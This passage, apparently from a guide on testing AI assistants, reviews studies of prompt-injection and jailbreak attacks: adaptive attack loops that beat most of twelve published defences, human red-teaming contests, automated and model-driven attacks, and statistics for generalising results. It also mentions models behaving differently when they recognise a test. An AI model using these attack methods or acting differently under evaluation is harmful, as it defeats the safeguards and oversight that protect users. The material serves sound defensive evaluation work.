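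Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* still requires a non-disclosure agreement, but the company has opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that anyone can use without one. Researchers who use this channel aren't paid, but they may tell other affected developers and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. According to Quartz (2026), the company is working on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

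The complaint about missing channels is the stronger part of the argument. Some secrecy is necessary, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. The case against secrecy is much stronger once the flaw is fixed.

A red teamer who submits a finding to a bounty programme may lose the right to publish it, so a firm running a study should read the programme's terms before anyone submits anything. The firm should also agree with its supplier in advance on who will receive reports, how long the supplier has to fix a flaw, and what the firm may publish if the supplier doesn't respond.

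## Setting human results beside benchmark scores

A supplier might report that a standard set of planted messages fools its email assistant 1% of the time, and a firm's red teamers might then fool it on their first afternoon. They could have succeeded because people are better attackers than programs, or because they rewrote their messages after each failure, which the benchmark didn't do but a program could. The firm needs to know which difference mattered, because rerunning a program after every update usually costs much less than hiring people again.

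### Twelve defences that looked strong

The most useful evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers chose an attack to suit each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

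Some of the defences add protective instructions to the model's prompt, while others train the model on known attacks or put a filter in front of it. Two use a hidden check that a successful injection should disturb. The automated attacks all ran as a loop in which a program proposed an attack, scored the system's response and used the most promising attempts to write new ones. For most of the prompt injections, the team used a version in which a language model wrote the new attempts, with a limit of 800 per case.

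The team ran this search on 80 prompt-injection cases and compared it with a single fixed attack template:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
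| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a firm relying on that attack couldn't have told which defence helped or whether the model needed one. Under the adaptive search, Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini considerably and Gemini hardly at all. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its robustness may come from blocking too much.

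The search could succeed without information about how a defence worked. Against MELON on an older open model, Llama 3.3, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. Search raised that to 76% without this information and to 95% with a full description of the defence. Most of the improvement came from trying again and learning from the responses. The team noticed no completely new tricks among the successful attacks.

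The team gave these attackers generous conditions. It assumed plenty of computing power, and in attacks on filters, the search program had access to the filter's confidence score. The fraudster who sends the invoice would have much less information. But the median number of tries before a success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, and anyone can send that many emails.

The team also left out defences that make an assistant settle its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the team's attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen cases. Such defences suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read a message before it can decide what to do. But the 12 failures don't prove that every defence would fail.

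### What people added

The same team ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. They succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none. This comparison makes people look far better than machines, but the team also ran its automated search on 29 of the scenarios:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 0% |
| Adaptive search | 69% |
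| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All participants together | 100% |

Allowing a program to adapt its attacks closes more than two-thirds of the gap between the benchmark and the participants. The best individual broke only about two more scenarios than the program, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than the program.

The remaining gap may exist partly because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the program ran only once on each. If the program had the same 31% chance of failing on every scenario, four independent runs would break about 99% of them (1 − 0.31⁴). But more runs wouldn't help if its methods can't handle the nine scenarios it failed to break. The team expects more runs to help significantly, because results varied a great deal between runs. A firm whose red teamers beat its program should therefore run the program several more times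 before concluding that human red teamers are necessary.

The contest's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it. PromptGuard only blocks messages, so it is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded often kept submitting shorter versions, and a few people doing this many times could have raised the rate. Different people may also have attacked the model with and without the filter. A firm can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to one setup or the other and counting successful people instead of successful submissions.

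Attacks on a few model and defence combinations had a success rate of 0.0%, which seems to contradict the claim that people broke all of them. This is probably because the headline result left out the contest's requirement that the agent also finish the user's task. A firm comparing people with programs has to apply the same success criterion to both.

### When programs do better

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a public site for practising attacks on AI systems. Most of the challenges involved getting a model to reveal a secret. The results seem to favour automated attacks. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

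The "automated" attackers were people who wrote scripts, so the study compares two ways people attack. Automation was also rare, appearing in 347 user-challenge pairs, about 5% of the total. More than half of those pairs also included manual sessions.

Scripts were more common on harder challenges, which should have lowered their success rate, but it was still higher than that of manual attempts on 25 of the 30 challenges. Differences in persistence are a more serious problem for the comparison. Mulla and colleagues had no record of who used a script, so they inferred it from behaviour. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used other software to refine the labels. The manual group therefore includes many people who tried a few times and left. People who write scripts are probably also more skilled and determined,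 and might have done better by hand too.

The choice of unit also matters. Only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded, and one automated session failed 613 times before it got the secret. Counted per attempt, the people working by hand might well have won. (The paper's average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right, because the 868 such sessions would then contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset.)

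Successful manual attackers took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated attackers. Mulla and colleagues warn that this difference partly reflects the choice of challenge, since people have little reason to write a script for something they can solve by hand in two minutes. They recommend that people look for promising ideas and use programs to try variations. The success of FAR.AI's expert-chosen attacks supports this advice.

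### Can a model replace the red teamer?

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. The researchers first removed the attacking models' refusal training. These models then used tactics borrowed from people, such as role-play and emotional appeals. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, were better attackers, and their success rate fell sharply once the target's exam score exceeded their own.

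The team fitted a curve to these results and used it to forecast how a human red teamer would do:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

Here logit(p) is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The team assumed the human would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula then gives a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that matches the human, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

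No people took part in the study by Panfilov and colleagues, so its forecast that human red teamers will become ineffective is about a hypothetical person represented only by an exam score. Exam scores also failed to predict the robustness of four early Llama models, which resisted attacks much better than their scores implied, probably because of heavy safety training. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse a trick they discover in one task on the next, which the attacks in the study didn't do. They cite earlier work in which the most capable attacking models performed as well as experienced human red teamers, so it is reasonable to think that models can do much of the red teaming. The forecast that people will become ineffective is much more speculative, partly because people can use the new models too.

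Anthropic's misuse reports show that many attackers already use AI agents, but mainly against ordinary computer systems, so the reports don't establish how well an agent would do against a defended email assistant. The UK AI Security Institute's automated jailbreaks of well-defended models are more relevant evidence. A firm should give at least some of its red teamers an agent and also run the agent alone. If the agent alone does as well as the people using it, the firm can rely on it for routine tests and save the experts for new features.

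### Different attackers find different weaknesses

Two attackers can have the same overall success rate but expose opposite weaknesses. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model, Llama 3.3, try to fool a classifier that judges whether a personal story is true or invented. Each attacker rewrote one story up to ten times without changing its meaning and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after every attempt. The analysis covered 223 attacks by people and 278 by the model.

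| Goal | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a true story look false | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make a false story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |

Averaged over both goals, people fooled the classifier about 52% of the time, and the model fooled it about 54% of the time. A firm testing a filter for fraudulent emails, where the attacker wants a lie to look true, would have badly underestimated the risk if it had studied only human attackers. It could not have learned this from the averages, which make the two attackers look interchangeable.

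The model sometimes fooled the classifier without being told to deceive. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase false stories, without mentioning lies or classifiers, a single rewrite made 35.4% of them pass as true. When they told it to deceive, the first rewrite worked 53.8% of the time. A firm that tests a filter should include ordinary paraphrases as a baseline, since an honest employee who tidies up a message with a chatbot could accidentally change how the filter classifies it.

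The researchers also had to make sure that both groups had done the same task, since an attacker could otherwise "succeed" by telling a different story. Independent raters checked whether the rewritten stories still matched a summary of the original, and the team dropped the 70 human rewrites with the lowest ratings, nearly a quarter of those remaining at that stage. It dropped none of the model's rewrites for low ratings, though it had already removed 52 that made the story too short.

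The experiment used one classifier and one fairly old model that was given no examples, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other systems. A newer model might well make the truth sound false. The experiment is still a good reason to report success separately for each goal, and to use both kinds of attacker when the threat model allows either.

### Adding ordinary use

NIST's pilot with chatbots for television, meals and travel added a comparison with people who weren't attacking. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested at three levels. In model testing, NIST sent each application a short list of fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an everyday purpose such as planning a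 meal.

NIST published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier. The headline scores combine several ratings. The table below also shows one of those ratings alone, the annotators' judgement of whether the application had violated its rules:

| Application | Measure | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | Headline score | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
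| Meal planner | Rule violations only | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Spoiler filter | Headline score | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Spoiler filter | Rule violations only | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Travel planner | Headline score | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Travel planner | Rule violations only | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |

The meal planner has the worst headline score on the fixed prompts and the best with ordinary users, while the reverse is true of the spoiler filter. These scores don't by themselves show that the spoiler filter had a weakness that only real use could reveal.

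The detailed ratings don't support that conclusion. NIST calculated the model-testing score from annotators' ratings alone. For the other two levels, the published numbers fit an equal average of annotators' ratings and testers' questionnaire answers. Ordinary users rated the spoiler filter poorly on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but on whether it had revealed spoilers, it got a risk score of 0, the best possible. Its high field score therefore reflects users' dissatisfaction much more than revealed spoilers. On rule violations alone, it did worst with red teamers, as one would expect.

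The apparent pattern also depends on how NIST combined the questionnaire answers. The users' part of the spoiler filter's field score matches the median of five questionnaire items, 5.00, but the mean of those items is 3.33. Using the mean would lower the field score from 4.29 to about 3.46, slightly below the red-team score, and the pattern would disappear.

The meal planner still does poorly on fixed prompts when only rule violations are counted, but that result comes from just eight prompts. Several combined a barbecue menu with a condition that makes it risky or awkward, such as a nut allergy or coeliac disease, and ordinary users may have asked for easier meals. The spoiler filter was tested on only three prompts and the travel planner on five, so one bad answer could change either score substantially.

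NIST didn't intend the prompts as a full benchmark. The draft plan, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), describes model testing as a check that an application works as claimed, and says the pilot would use far fewer tests and people than a full evaluation. Annotators labelled 508 conversations, or about 24 per application at each level if they were evenly divided. The published scores have no margins of error. NIST also warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task.

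Each application's overall score is the highest of its three level scores. This is cautious because a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another. But it also means the overall score can come from a different kind of problem in each application. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from its answers to eight prompts, and the spoiler filter's 4.29 largely from users who found it unhelpful.

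In the pilot, NIST decided which ratings would measure which risk only after testing had finished. In future, it planned to decide this at the design stage, consider giving some ratings more weight, and carry uncertainty through to the final scores. NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published in September 2026, sets out the components that an evaluation of this kind needs. A firm that follows the approach should choose the ratings before it collects data, and ask at least one identical question at every level so that it can compare the answers directly.

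### What to do when the results disagree

The firm can save money by starting with the cheapest test. Fixed attacks will catch known weaknesses, and an adaptive program can then look for variations. The firm can pay red teamers to concentrate on whatever the program couldn't break, and observe ordinary users once the obvious faults are gone. If the results disagree, the right response depends on which test found the problem:

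| Pattern | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks fail, but an adaptive program succeeds | Disregard the benchmark score. Fix the weakness and rerun the program before paying red teamers. |
| The program fails, but red teamers succeed | Run the program several more times, then give it the red teamers' ideas. If it still fails, include people in every round of testing. |
| The program succeeds, but red teamers fail | Replay its attacks under the red teamers' conditions. If they work, the red teamers needed more time or better tools. If they don't, the program probably had access that a real attacker would lack. |
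| Fixed prompts cause failures that people rarely encounter | Read the failures. Correct any scoring errors, and fix real faults that could cause serious harm even if they are rare. |
| Red teamers succeed, but nothing goes wrong in the field | Find out how many attacks reached the assistant. If there were only a few, rely on the red-team result. |
| Attacks fail, but field results are poor | Separate security failures from bad service. Add any new attacks to the tests, and check whether the safeguards are making the assistant less useful. |

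A period with no reported successful attacks in deployment is especially easy to misread. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 messages in a month and ten of them contain injections. If each injection has a 2% chance of working, the firm has an 82% chance of seeing no successful attack (0.98¹⁰). With an assistant ten times as vulnerable, it would still have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). The firm would also have to be sure that it would have noticed a successful attack.

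## Generalising from participants to real attackers and users

When a firm tests its email assistant, it learns how the assistant holds up against recruited participants, who are not criminals trying to rob the firm. A result's *external validity* is the extent to which it holds for other people, settings and times. According to *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to running experiments over the internet, external validity depends at least on how closely the participants resemble the people of interest and how closely the set-up resembles real life.

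How much the choice of participants matters also depends on the question. The guide notes that researchers feel fairly confident using a *convenience sample*, meaning whoever is easy to recruit, to test whether a drug is toxic, but not to test whether it works. Attack studies have a similar asymmetry. If three students get the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, the firm knows that the assistant can fail, whoever the students are. If the students fail, the firm has learned little about whether professional fraudsters would succeed.

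### How participants differ from attackers

Some differences between participants and attackers make the assistant look safer than it is, and others make it look weaker.

| Difference | Likely bias | How to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Beginners make the assistant look too safe. Experts make it look too weak against ordinary criminals. | Have everyone attack the same practice target first, and report results by score. |
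| Motive | Participants stop when a prize seems out of reach, so the assistant looks too safe against someone after a large payment. | Vary the reward at random, and ask people why they stopped. |
| Time | Short sessions make it look too safe. | Give a smaller group weeks instead of hours. |
| Fear of prosecution | Participants take risks that criminals might avoid, so it looks too weak. | Recalculate the results as if the first alarm had ended each attack. |
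| Teamwork | People working alone make it look too safe against gangs. | Compare teams with the same number of people working separately. |
| Language | Testing in one language makes it look too safe if the safeguards are worse in others. | Have native speakers of other languages attempt the same scenarios. |
| Familiarity with AI | Newcomers make it look too safe. AI specialists make it look too weak against ordinary criminals. | Report results by previous use, and give one group training and an AI agent. |

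Recruits don't always have the skills they claim, particularly when the pay is good. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, describe testing 16 screening questions on a total of 249 programmers and non-programmers, and recommend six of them. Researchers can screen attackers for skill by having them attack a practice target.

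Students are the usual substitute for professionals. *Lost at C* (2022), a study of AI coding assistants and security, justifies this by arguing that computing students will soon work as developers. That argument doesn't apply to fraudsters. A student may understand how the assistant works better than a fraudster does, but be worse at writing a convincing fake invoice.

Fear of prosecution is the hardest difference between participants and real attackers to reproduce. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, tried to simulate it with students who had some experience of hacking contests or web security. The students attacked three practice websites in turn. After each success they could stop and keep their winnings, or continue for a larger reward and risk losing everything. They saw warnings that the attack might be detected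 and investigated. None of the 17 students in the analysis stopped to protect their winnings. Yang and colleagues suggest that curiosity outweighed the risk, or that the sums were too small. Losing a bonus is very different from going to prison, so the result doesn't show that real attackers ignore the risk of prosecution.

A firm can use its study logs to estimate how much caution would reduce attackers' success. Suppose 12 participants broke the assistant, but nine of them set off an alarm before they succeeded. An attacker who stops at the first sign of detection would have succeeded in only three of those cases. This estimate is too low for cautious attackers, who would presumably have chosen from the start methods less likely to set off an alarm.

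The students also attacked a website with eight hidden flaws and could search for as long as they liked. The six who stopped because they were satisfied with their progress found about two fewer flaws than the others. The group was small, and the researchers had to judge from written answers who was satisfied. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a participant's belief that they found everything as evidence that they did. A firm could tell participants that more weaknesses remain and see how many find another.

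Comparisons between teams and individuals need to account for team size, because three people have more chances to succeed than one even if they never speak to each other. If 10% of individuals break the assistant, a group of three people working separately has a 27% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9³). Cooperation helps only if teams of three succeed more than 27% of the time.

### How participants differ from users

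*Human Factors in Security Research* (Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on the human side of computer security from 2008 to 2018. It found 557 papers at 14 leading conferences and closely examined all 48 on experts, such as developers and system administrators, and a random 48 on ordinary users. University students were the most common participants in both groups, though only one paper set out to study students. Where papers gave participants' locations, most participants were in North America or Europe. Only seven papers in each group took steps to make their results apply more widely, such as recruiting from a broader population. Many others only mentioned the problem as a limitation.

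Online recruitment reaches beyond the university, but the people it attracts may still differ from the public. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, put 30 questions about privacy and security to 800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and to two groups of 800 on Prolific. They compared the answers with those of 4,272 American adults whom the Pew Research Center had surveyed in 2019, using a carefully drawn national sample. For each question they calculated

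distance = ½ × Σ |share giving an answer online − share giving it in the population|

The sum is over the possible answers. On one factual question, 62.6% of the public answered correctly, 9.3% answered wrongly and 28.2% weren't sure. Among Prolific participants, 86.6% answered correctly, 2.8% answered wrongly and 10.6% weren't sure. The distance between the two groups is 0.24, so about a quarter of the Prolific group would have had to answer differently to match the public.

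One of the Prolific groups matched the US census on age, sex and ethnicity. Its average distance from the public was 0.05 for opinions about how organisations behave and 0.07 for personal experiences, but 0.23 for knowledge and 0.22 for behaviour, though the behaviour questions were mostly about social media, which people may have used differently by 2022. People on Prolific answered the factual questions correctly more often than the public did, and people on Mechanical Turk answered them incorrectly more often.

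The participants in HAT-Lab, the study in which an AI agent worked for the attacker, also came from Prolific and probably knew more about security than most office workers. If knowledge helps people notice attacks, the public would notice even fewer than these participants did. But the IT professionals among them did no better than the others, so the bias may be small. A firm can avoid this uncertainty by recruiting people who do the job in question, such as accounts staff from other companies.

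Researchers can also introduce bias when they clean their data. Many discard participants who fail an attention check, such as a question that tells them which answer to select. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) warns that this could distort research on phishing, because careless people use email too. Suppose 70% of a firm's workers are attentive and notice 12% of attacks, while the other 30% are careless and notice 2%. The true rate is 9%, but a study that excluded the careless workers would report 12%.

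However, 39.1% of responses on Mechanical Turk failed a check that asked people to define digital privacy in their own words, and many of these may have come from bots rather than careless people. When Tang and colleagues removed the failed responses, weighted the results and restricted the age and education of the sample, the average distance fell from 0.29 to 0.17. A firm should exclude bots and keep inattentive humans. If it can't tell them apart, it should report the results with and without the suspect responses.

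Attacks are also far more common in studies than at work. Das, Baki and colleagues (2019) note in *SOK*, a survey of phishing research, that a large company may handle millions of legitimate emails a day and only tens or hundreds of attacks. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, and a warning system catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, fewer than 1% of the flagged messages will be attacks. The test of HAT-Lab's alerts was much easier, since every task contained an attack.

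*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a four-week study that repeatedly questioned the same employees and found that their security behaviour varied over time. A single quiet session may therefore miss mistakes that a careful accountant makes on a busy day, such as paying the wrong account.

### Comparing studies with real behaviour

Researchers can rarely check a study's results against what people really do. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did so for software updates in *Asking for a Friend*. They showed 2,092 people real update messages for programs such as Firefox and asked how soon they would install the update. They then compared the answers with records from 517,932 computers whose users had received the same updates.

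Participants typically said they would update within a week, while most real users took a few weeks. The true gap is probably wider, because the team included only computers that eventually installed the update. Participants said they would advise a friend to update immediately.

The survey correctly identified some influences on people's behaviour. People who had updated promptly in the past installed the next update sooner, in both the survey and the records, although the survey overstated the link. It did not predict how details of the message, such as its length or whether it mentioned a restart, affected behaviour. A firm that wants to know which of two warnings makes people check an invoice should therefore watch them handle invoices rather than ask which warning they prefer.

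Watching people is better than asking them what they do, but they may still behave differently in a study. Redmiles and colleagues cite a study that compared the passwords people created for researchers with their real ones. Only 46% of participants behaved as they did in real life. The match improved when the researchers left out people who admitted they hadn't behaved normally, so it is worth asking participants at the end of a session whether they did.

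Hiding that a study is taking place may matter less than hiding its subject. Naiakshina and colleagues set up a fake company and hired freelance programmers to build a registration page, which had to store users' passwords. They later repeated the task with freelancers who knew it was research, and found no significant difference in how securely the two groups stored passwords. But in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, an earlier experiment with students, 14 of the 20 who were told that the task was about security tried to store passwords securely, compared with two of the 20 who weren't told. A firm can therefore tell participants that they are in a study as long as it doesn't reveal that the study is about attacks.

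### Reweighting the results

If a firm has recruited the wrong mix of attackers, it can give each group's result the weight that the group has in the real world:

estimated success rate = Σ (group's share of real attackers × group's success rate in the study)

Suppose 30% of experts and 2% of hobbyists break the assistant, and 80% of the participants are experts. The overall rate in the study is

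0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 2% = 24.4%

If only 2% of real attackers are experts, the estimate becomes

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 2% ≈ 2.6%

The main difficulty is knowing the real shares. Misuse reports and decoys don't reveal them reliably, so the firm should try several values. The estimated success rate is 2.3% with 1% experts and 4.8% with 10%. The firm should also use shares of attacks rather than of attackers. If experts are 2% of attackers but each one targets 20 times as many firms as a hobbyist, they carry out about 29% of attacks, and the estimate rises to 10%.

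Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because it gives the most weight to the group with the fewest participants. If the study had 200 experts and 50 hobbyists, the hobbyists' 2% represents one person. The true rate for hobbyists could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 10.6%, so even if the experts' 30% were exact, the overall rate, estimated at 2.6%, could be from under 1% to 11%. A firm mainly concerned about hobbyists should recruit more of them.

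The weights must also account for whatever makes the groups behave differently. On Mechanical Turk, adjusting for age, sex, education and race, and leaving out older people with no college education, reduced the average distance from the public only from 0.29 to 0.28. For attackers, weighting by experience with AI systems and available time is probably more useful than weighting by age or sex.

Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the study. If no participant resembles a state team (hackers who work for a government), the firm has no success rate for such teams to put in the formula. If one attacker in 1,000 is a state team, the overall estimate would be about 2.6% if these teams always failed and 2.7% if they always succeeded, so the firm could not tell from the estimate whether a foreign government can read its mail. The firm should say that its estimate leaves out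 state teams, and treat a long test by well-equipped experts as the closest substitute.

### When nobody succeeds

If 60 people attack the assistant and all of them fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the true success rate. The rule comes from a short calculation. If a share p of attackers were able to succeed, the chance that n randomly chosen attackers would all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

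(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n when n is reasonably large. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 400 similar people attack the firm over a year, a rate of 5% would mean about 20 successes. To lower the limit to 1%, the firm would need about 300 participants, and all of them would have to fail.

In the rule, n is the number of independent attackers. If the 60 people worked in 12 teams of five, the firm has 12 results, and as many as 22% of such teams might succeed. The limit also applies only to people like the participants, with the same tools and time, so if 60 students fail in an afternoon, the firm can't use that result to set a limit on what a criminal gang could do in a month.

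### Attack types that nobody has found

A study also misses some kinds of attack, and researchers can estimate how much they matter. The method takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it for wartime codebreaking:

chance that the next success is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all successes

Suppose red teamers produce 40 successful attacks on the email assistant, and the firm sorts them into nine types. Five of the types appear 15, 9, 6, 4 and 2 times, and the other four appear once each. Dividing the four types that appear once by the 40 successes gives an estimate of 4/40, so about one in ten further successes would be of a type the firm hasn't seen.

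The formula works because each success can serve as a test of the others. If we set aside one of the 40 successes, the other 39 will include its type unless that type appeared only once. Four of the 40 were the only success of their type, so 10% of the successes would have been of a type not found among the other 39.

The estimate depends on how finely the firm divides attacks into types, so it should write down its sorting rules before it looks at the attacks. The estimate also depends on how the firm counts near-copies. If one person sent the same idea 15 times with small changes, those 15 successes are one discovery. Counting them once leaves 26 successes, five of which are now the only one of their type, and the estimate rises to 5/26, or 19%.

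Good–Turing estimation measures how often new types would appear if the same people continued in the same way. It doesn't measure how many types remain or how harmful they are. Attackers also change their methods after a fix. Suppose 3% of attempts succeed and the firm blocks all nine known types. Unseen types would still succeed in about 0.3% of attempts on the original estimate, but the rate would rise as attackers gave up on the blocked methods and looked for new ones.

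### Attacks that everyone can copy

If one attacker in 1,000 can find a message that fools the assistant, the average success rate is only 0.1%, but among 3,000 attackers there is a 95% chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If each person who finds it has a 10% chance of publishing it, there is about a 26% chance that it becomes public, after which the average attacker's skill hardly matters because other attackers can copy the message.

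Copying also undermines the reweighted estimate. That estimate was low because 98% of attackers were hobbyists, who rarely succeeded on their own. If an expert publishes a working message and half of the hobbyists can use it, the overall success rate rises from 2.6% to about 50%.

The firm can measure this by giving a working attack to participants who failed to find one and asking them to use it against a different employee and supplier. If they succeed within minutes, one expert's discovery endangers every customer of the assistant. If they fail because the message relied on details of one deal, the average is a better guide. The firm should report separately how many people found an attack and how many could use one they were given. It should also test how quickly the assistant's vendor can block an attack once it is public, since that determines how long copies of it will work.

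### How results age

A study describes a particular system, its attackers and its users at one time. All three change, so the study's results go out of date, much as a detector trained on last year's attacks misses more of the new ones.

Repeating a study a year later won't by itself show whether the system or the attackers have changed. Suppose 10% of participants break version A of the assistant in January, and 8% of a new group break version B in December. If other December participants attack version A and 20% of them succeed, version B is much harder to break than version A, and attackers now succeed against version A twice as often as in January, perhaps because they use better AI agents. To make this comparison, the firm needs the supplier to keep a working copy of the old version, and it has to assign the December participants to the two versions at random.

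Users can become more or less careful over time. News of a large fraud may make accounts staff more careful about changed bank details, while a year of accurate summaries may make them less careful. The firm can run a small study every few months with new participants and the same tasks. It shouldn't invite the original participants back, because they learned what to look for in their debriefing.

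Even the pool of participants on a recruitment site changes, so a firm can't use an old study to show that the site is still reliable. In *How Well Do My Results Generalize?*, Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek compared online surveys with a sample of the American public, using data from 2013 to 2017. They found that Mechanical Turk gave a fairly accurate picture of people who were under 50 or had some college education. When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022, this was no longer true.

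The assistant may also behave differently if its underlying model recognises that it is being tested. For example, an inbox that contains only a dozen invoices from companies with invented names doesn't look much like a real one. The study might overestimate the assistant's robustness if the model becomes unusually careful, or underestimate it if the model follows a strange instruction because no real money seems to be involved.

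A firm can look for this effect by sending the same injections to two inboxes, one obviously artificial and one modelled on its own, with years of ordinary correspondence and mistakes. If the success rates differ, the realistic inbox is the better guide. If they are the same, the model may be behaving normally in both, or it may have recognised both as tests. Where the supplier gives access to the model's written reasoning, the firm can search it for remarks about being tested, though a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

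### Comparisons between systems

Researchers who rely on convenience samples can answer many of these objections well, because they often only need to know which of two systems is harder to attack, not exactly how many real attackers would succeed. A biased sample may give the correct ranking if the bias affects both systems equally.

The password studies support this reply. Company developers stored passwords more securely than students or freelancers did, so the students' results were a poor estimate of how professionals perform. But asking for security made a difference in all three groups, and students and company developers both did better when their programming toolkit had secure storage built in. Naiakshina and colleagues conclude that students are suitable participants for studies that compare conditions.

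For this to work with attackers, the firm still has to assign people to the assistants at random, and some of those people have to succeed. If no student breaks either assistant, the firm can't use the study to rank the two assistants.

It also matters whether the two systems have different weaknesses. Suppose assistant A has a filter that stops well-known attacks, while assistant B has fewer filters but needs approval for risky actions:

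| Attackers | Break assistant A | Break assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1% | 4% |
| Experts | 40% | 20% |
| Study with 80% experts | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Population with 2% experts | 1.8% | 4.3% |

A study made up mostly of experts would favour B, although A is harder to break for the attackers the firm mostly faces. The firm can check for this by comparing the systems within each group. If A had held up better against both hobbyists and experts, it would also hold up better against any mixture of the two, so the firm wouldn't need to know the real share of each. The comparison would still leave out state teams, who might find a weakness in A that nobody else would look for.

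Comparisons are less reliable when the difference between the options is subtle. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues mention Google research on browser warnings that a connection may not be secure, in which the warnings that performed best in surveys didn't always perform best with real users. Two wordings of a warning differ much less than two programming toolkits, and their effect depends on how closely people read them, which is likely to differ between a study and everyday work.

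Even when the ranking is right, the size of the difference may not be the same for real attackers. If 20% of students break one assistant and 10% break the other, the second isn't necessarily twice as safe against criminals, and neither figure shows whether it is safe enough to use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends that researchers state which population an estimate is for, and not describe "350 crowdworkers" as "users". The firm could follow this advice by writing that, among computing students who each had four hours, half as many broke the second assistant as the first.

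## Using the results in a deployment decision

To decide whether to release an assistant, a developer has to estimate how much harm the release would add and compare that with a limit it chose in advance. It can't decide just from knowing that red teamers needed 40 hours to break the assistant's safeguards and that novices who get the assistant's help are better at fraud.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this calculation for a hypothetical developer. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer argues that an AI assistant won't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a threshold. The case covers only novices who work alone with less than $30,000 and whose attempts take more than two weeks. The assistant would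 be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it lacks the ability to help with this misuse.

### Estimating the added risk

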